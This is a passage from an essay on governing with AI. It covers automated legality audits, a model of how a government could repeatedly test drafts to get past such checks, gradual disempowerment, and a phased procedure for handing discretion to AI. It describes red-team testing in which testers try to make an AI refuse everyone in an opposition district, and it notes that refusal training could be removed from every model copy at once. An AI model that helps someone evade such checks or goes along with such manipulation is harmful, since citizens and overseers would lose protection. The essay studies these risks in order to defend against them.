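An auditing system gives whoever configures it influence over every office at once. A minister who wanted to cut spending could set it to flag offices that approve unusually often but not those that refuse unusually often. Officials would soon learn that refusing was safe. Every flag would be accurate, and nobody would have to order an unlawful refusal.

Peterson examines a less obvious danger, in which a new government leaves the checking system unchanged and learns to get past it. Before an agency can use AI to check whether actions are lawful, it must turn vague laws into stable criteria that an action either passes or fails. A government with bad intentions can draft a policy, see whether it passes, revise it and try again. With human officials, it would have to persuade many people to go along, and some might refuse or call a journalist.

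Peterson's argument is a mathematical model and doesn't draw on field evidence, but a simplified version shows how the risk adds up. Suppose each draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the checks and doing lasting damage. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

A government that can try 50 drafts at each of 20 decision points has 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of success. If it can try only 10 at each point, the chance falls to 18%.

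In the model, better records reduce the risk because outsiders can spot abuse and challenge it, but uniform criteria increase the risk because a draft that passes in one place will probably pass everywhere. Reforms tend to bring both, so early reforms may protect citizens while later ones make the system easier to exploit. A heavy workload also pushes agencies towards uniformity, because if the auditor refers more files than its panels can read, the easiest solution is to count fewer cases as doubtful.

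Peterson's remedies are to limit how many drafts officials can test, separate the people who run the checks from those who carry out policy, and make it possible to reverse harmful actions quickly. Peterson expects that later governments would only partly undo a risky system, because public services would depend on it by then, so it is better to put these safeguards in place at the start.

If courts deferred to the audit, a government that learned to pass it would also get the benefit of the doubt in court. Australian ministers gained a similar advantage when they cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. A claimant could still look for a specific flaw, but she would need an expert to read the dossier.

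The choice of auditor therefore matters a great deal. Caputo suggests a combination of agencies' own audit units, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central reviewer, possibly in the White House budget office. The budget office works for the president, whereas the Government Accountability Office works for Congress. Courts would be safer relying on audits from an office the president doesn't control.

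### Compared with no review at all

Caputo has a good reply to many of these objections. People can't read the millions of decisions that agencies make each year, so for most of those decisions the alternative is "not human review but no review". Without the audit, the claimants at Harbour Street couldn't have known that other offices approved people like them. The auditor doesn't decide claims, so a false alarm wastes the panel's time but doesn't take away anyone's benefit.

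This reply works only if the auditor adds to existing checks. A short-staffed agency could use a clean audit of 40,000 files as a reason to stop checking random samples by hand or to make appeals harder. Then nobody would be likely to find the errors both models make, and claimants could end up worse off than before the agency had an auditor.

Caputo also says he would be proved wrong if the cost of auditing AI systems rose as fast as their complexity, because the dossier would then become one more layer of paperwork. Finding that out could take years, but an agency could test an auditor's usefulness much sooner by running it on old decisions that contain a fault that staff discovered later. The agency should choose a fault that never made the news, because a model may recognise a well-known case such as Robodebt from its training data.

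## Proposals for governments staffed by both people and advanced AI

Many arguments for keeping officials depend on what machines do badly. Allegheny's caseworkers were useful partly because they knew what a caller had alleged, which was information the model lacked. If AI learns to perform all eight functions well, these arguments will weaken, and a government that wants people to keep some of the functions will need other reasons.

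### A rule for weaker machines

*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) introduced the idea of *artificial discretion*, meaning discretion that an AI system exercises in place of an official. Its framework covers systems that collect or simplify data, systems that advise a person, and systems that act alone. Given the AI of the time, it implied that a machine should act alone only if the task was clear, repeatable and fairly simple. Under this rule, which is similar to one in Finnish law, software could renew a fishing licence for anyone who had paid, but could only advise on whether someone with an old conviction is fit to drive a taxi.

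Simple tasks aren't always safe to automate. Engstrom (2024) points out in *The Automated State* that many notorious failures in American benefit systems involved basic if-then rules, not machine learning. In Michigan, thousands of people lost unemployment benefits after a crude program wrongly flagged them for fraud and gave them only a few days to respond.

Automating only simple tasks can also skew whom the government investigates. Bullock and colleagues describe how the US tax authority audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to handle. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. Rich people's returns are too complicated for the software, so a more capable system might spread audits more fairly.

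Justin Bullock co-wrote both papers, and the later one explains why the 2019 rule may not last. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system would do the hard work better than people, too. Good government would then seem to require giving most tasks to an "artificial bureaucrat", and a manager would need a reason to assign a task to a person. Officials' knowledge of how their office really works would protect them from replacement only for a while, because AI agents would learn it by working beside them.

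The 2019 rule could rest on the belief that machines judge badly or on the belief that people should make the judgments, and only the first weakens as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* treats the choice as constitutional and proposes keeping decisions under human control if they involve fairness, equity or rights. That test is hard to apply because nearly every refusal of a benefit involves at least one of the three.

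### An overbearing state or a hollow one

Bullock and colleagues borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. AI could push a country out of the corridor by making either one too powerful relative to the other.

One danger is a state that can watch everyone and enforce every rule. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly let it pass. A law that legislators wrote with that leniency in mind becomes much harsher when a machine detects every breach. AI could also concentrate control by letting a few people direct work that once needed thousands of officials.

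Refusing to automate isn't necessarily safe either, because an agency may be unable to keep up with people who use AI. Suppose an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year, 5% of the people refused appeal, and each appeal takes four hours of staff time. The agency needs two or three staff to handle the appeals. If everyone gets a free AI assistant that writes appeals, and half of the people refused use it, the agency needs 25. People with better AI than the government's could also hide income in arrangements that inspectors don't have time to untangle.

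Bullock and colleagues propose a hybrid government that combines AI's computing power with the judgment and accountability of human administrators. They expect officials to direct AI agents, check their output and choose the goals. In one example, several agents research a policy question and merge their findings, and a human administrator approves or rejects the recommendation. The administrator could easily end up just pressing a button, as the Dutch grant officers did.

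The proposal doesn't explain how the administrator would avoid that fate. It recommends flexibility, oversight and small local trials, but it doesn't specify which functions people should keep, what evidence an agency needs before handing a function to AI, or how to take it back. Some vagueness is reasonable in a paper about technology that was still some way off. But an agency acting on the proposal would still have to work out why people should keep each function and whether that reason will last.

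### Skill and legitimacy

Skill is the reason for having people decide cases that better AI weakens most directly. An official who understands an unusual household better than the software does should decide that household's claim, but she loses this advantage if the software comes to understand the household better. Her other advantage, knowing things the software doesn't have in its data, will shrink as agencies give it more information. The agency will still need skilled people to check the system for as long as they can improve its decisions.

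Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that the legitimacy of American agencies, meaning the public's grounds for accepting their authority, rests on faith in their expertise. Better AI would give an agency more expertise, but that expertise might belong to the company that built the model. Citizens could fairly ask why they should defer to an agency that buys its judgments and can't evaluate them.

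Accuracy alone may not satisfy the law. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, discusses a 1960 rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting American airline flights, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, and an AI system that weighed hundreds of factors would ground fewer. But the system might also find that pilots who buy a certain breakfast fruit have more heart attacks. Bell doubts that the law would accept a rule based on a correlation nobody can explain, even if it predicts well, because people are entitled to have agencies judge them by announced criteria that make some sense.

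So better AI weakens this reason only if it also gives explanations that people can inspect, and even then only for part of the work. Voters choose a government to set goals, such as how much to spend on grants and who deserves them. A machine that predicted those choices perfectly still wouldn't have been elected, and voters couldn't remove it.

### Responsibility

Schmitz and Bryson give the most developed argument for keeping responsibility with people. They define a *moral agent* as someone others can hold responsible. A moral agent must understand the rules, and penalties must have a lasting deterrent effect on them. An official fears losing her job, her reputation or her freedom, and she can't switch that fear off. An engineer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but another engineer can later remove that response or delete the system's memory of being penalised. Switching off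 a faulty model may be a sensible repair, but it doesn't count as punishment.

If people nevertheless treat the system as the one at fault, responsibility disappears into what Schmitz and Bryson call an *ethics sink*. They think agencies create these sinks through the way they design their offices and buy their software, and can therefore avoid them. Their moral agency framework has three rules:

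1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that run through people.
2. Make sure people can verify that an AI system's output is correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't damage the agency's legitimacy or its *stewardship*, meaning its capacity to keep the state stable over the long term.

The word "just" in the first rule matters because an official who can be punished for a decision but is not free to change it is a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine.

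The second rule will be harder to follow as AI improves. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people will always be able to check an agency's AI as long as the laws that go in and the decisions that come out are readable. Their example is software that marks where two documents disagree, which a person can check by reading both. This works for documents, but if a model predicts that a child will be safe at home, an official can read the prediction and still have no idea whether it is correct.

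Better AI doesn't weaken the argument from responsibility, since a more accurate system is no easier to punish. But the argument reserves less work for people than it seems to. A minister already answers for thousands of officials whose files she never reads. She could answer for an AI system in the same way, provided that she could find out how well it worked and stop it. Responsibility therefore requires a person for the eighth function, answering for the result, and enough human supervision for that person to answer honestly. It doesn't require a person to decide each case. It also does little good if nobody enforces it, as the long aftermath of Robodebt showed.

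### Dignity

According to Engstrom, critics of automated government complain that it treats citizens as "embodiments of their data" and so fails to respect them as individuals. Someone who holds this view could accept that the machine's decision was right and still object that nobody listened to her. Bullock and colleagues cite economists who expect some "nostalgic" jobs to survive because people will still want a human to make decisions that carry moral weight.

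Better AI doesn't change the principle, but it does change how machines compare with officials. An official with five minutes per file may not listen much either, while a machine can let someone talk for as long as she likes and remember all of it. Some people would probably rather describe their debts or their incontinence to software than to a stranger. Others would find that humiliating. This supports giving everyone an easy way to reach a person who can change the result, but not making everyone wait for one. The option has to be usable in practice. If asking for a person adds three months to a claim, only people with savings can afford to wait.

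### People who can refuse an order

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator has to avoid driving away the people who carry out his orders. If AI does most of this work, rulers can safely ignore the public even if no AI system rebels, and elections may continue without having much effect.

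The closest existing comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens, and tends to be less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, however, which may be a reason to put protections in place early.

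An unlawful order is more likely to be reported if many officials are needed to carry it out. Suppose an order requires 500 officials, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to a journalist or a court. If they act independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will report it. If ten people can carry out the same order with AI, the chance falls to just under 10%. In practice, officials don't act independently, because they fear the same boss and copy one another, so the 99% figure is too high. A report also helps only if someone acts on it, as Centrelink's staff found.

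Schmitz and Bryson add that an agency is more stable when its officials hold different moral views, so that one notices cruelty and another notices waste. Thousands of copies of one model would judge every case with the same outlook. A developer could train the model to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened employees. But the copies would probably all refuse or all comply, and a government that controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

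Human officials can refuse to carry out orders they object to. This reason for keeping them becomes stronger as AI grows more capable, because a government then needs fewer people's cooperation. Rulers are also least likely to keep officials for this reason. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers may like AI precisely because it doesn't build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

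They think simply requiring human oversight would mostly be a stopgap. The more value is lost by following such a rule, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that keep the rule may fall behind those that don't. That pressure seems much stronger for an army than for a benefits office, which has no foreign competitor, though a finance ministry can put just as much pressure on the office. Keeping officials also preserves only one of the ways states depend on people, and it wouldn't help much if the government's money came almost entirely from taxing AI companies.

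### What citizens pay for human officials

Reserving a function for human officials may benefit some people and harm others. Engstrom cites research on American disability judges, some of whom granted 10% of claims and others 90%. Differences between their cases could hardly explain so wide a gap, so a claimant's income depended partly on which judge heard the claim. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human errors in government have caused major tragedies as well as everyday inefficiency. Officials also discriminate, as the grants officer did when he cut a student's award because she could sew.

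Officials also don't reliably resist bad orders. Robodebt had many human managers, some of whom hid its legal problems. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge that a disciplined civil service can help a new government with "evil" aims change policy quickly. This evidence suggests that having many officials makes abuse harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

The experiments on human review showed that giving people the last word may not improve decisions either. Bell warns that overrides can also bring back the inconsistency that the agency bought the algorithm to remove. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve both expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system.

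Automating only the easy work, as the 2019 rule recommends, might also leave people with difficult cases waiting almost as long as before. Suppose 60,000 people a year appeal to an office that can decide 50,000 cases. After three years, 30,000 appeals are waiting, and a new one takes about seven months to reach the front of the queue. Now suppose that AI takes the simplest 40% of all appeals, including those in the queue. Officials are left with 36,000 new appeals a year and a backlog of 18,000. At their old speed, they would clear the backlog in about 15 months. But if the harder cases left to them take 30% longer than the old average, clearing it would take more than seven years.

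An agency can reduce some of these problems while still leaving decisions to people. The US Social Security Administration has a program called Insight that checks judges' draft decisions for errors, such as citations of regulations that don't exist. It also identifies judges whose results are unusual.

### Governing people and doing tasks

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke up for human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will and said that AI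 should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei opposes letting AI govern but sees clear benefits in letting it do many tasks, such as driving a car, and he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

In a public agency, the same action can be both a task and an act of governing. Renewing a nurse's residency, for example, is a task that software can complete, but it is also a state decision about whether she may stay. Asking who can change the criteria and who can change the result helps show who is governing.

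For the reasons above, elected officials and the people who answer to them should keep setting the rules and answering for the results, however good AI becomes. Those reasons don't require a person to gather routine facts or apply a formula, but anyone who asks should have a person hear their case or review the decision. Machines can do most of the reading needed to supervise the system, but people need to check some cases independently and keep the power to stop it.

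Discretion is the hardest part of official work to divide between people and machines. Skill will stop being a reason to reserve it for people, and a machine can exercise it without undermining responsibility or dignity if a person can reopen the case. But to guard against abuse, decisions that take away someone's child, home or freedom should need the agreement of several people, even if a machine would judge better. This will sometimes produce worse decisions, and a government should admit that when it defends the arrangement.

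### Rules for moving a function

None of these works gives a full procedure for handing a government function to AI. The table separates what scholars have proposed or governments have enacted from what is only inferred from the arguments.

| Rule | Already proposed or enacted | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | Green: justify the tool, and show that any oversight works, before adopting it | Compare AI with officials on the same cases, with the pass mark set in advance |
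| Trial period | Bullock and colleagues: experiments, including local ones | A fixed length and a random share of cases |
| Authority that expires | US budget office: yearly recertification, but only for waivers | The whole system loses its authority unless an outside body renews it |
| Tested way back | Schmitz and Bryson: enough staff to absorb a crisis | A yearly drill with the AI switched off |
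| A named person who answers | Schmitz and Bryson: human accountability; Finland: named people for testing and monitoring | The same person can stop the system |

Suppose a benefits agency receives 24,000 requests a year to cancel debts that people can't afford to repay. Each request takes an official two hours, so the work occupies 30 full-time staff. The law gives officials discretion, and the agency wants AI to exercise it.

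For the first three months, the AI and the officials decide the same 6,000 requests independently, and only the officials' decisions count. If they disagree on 600, a panel reviews those files without knowing who decided what. It also reviews 300 files on which they agreed, in case both made the same mistake. The agency has already published the standards the AI must meet, including for small groups such as people with disabilities, and it counts delay as a harm. If officials take ten weeks and the AI takes a day, the AI could deserve to pass with a slightly higher error rate than theirs, but the agency should decide how much higher before it sees the results.

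For the next six months, the AI decides a random half of the requests. This shows what a comparison on paper can't, such as whether people understand the letters and whether those the AI refuses fall behind with their rent. Anyone can still ask for an official.

If the trial goes well, the AI gets authority for two years. The end date requires the agency to show that the system should continue. Otherwise, anyone who finds a fault would have to persuade the agency to stop a system that everybody relies on. A major change to the model should end the authority early, because the earlier evidence came from a different system. Renewal could still become a formality, especially if the agency itself grants it or has no staff left who could do the AI's work.

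The agency therefore keeps officials on a random 10% of requests, which takes three staff. In a week without the AI, about 460 requests would arrive and those three could decide about 46. A yearly drill would show whether the agency could borrow enough trained people from other teams to decide the rest. The drill should cover losing the supplier as well as finding a fault in the AI, because Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider could go bankrupt, lose interest or use the government's dependence as leverage.

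While requests pile up, the agency can stop collecting the debts, so the delay harms nobody. Few functions have such a fallback. A child protection agency can't pause its cases, so it would need to keep far more trained staff before handing any work to AI.

The person who answers for the system needs the test results, the time to read them and the power to switch it off, or she will take the blame for failures she could not prevent. She also needs protection from her own superiors. Schmitz and Bryson suggest that testers act as a hostile new government and see how quickly they could turn the system against the public. In this case, they might try to make the AI refuse everyone in a district that voted for the opposition. If one minister could do that with a private instruction, the agency should require a second office to approve every change to the criteria and publish each change before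 it takes effect.
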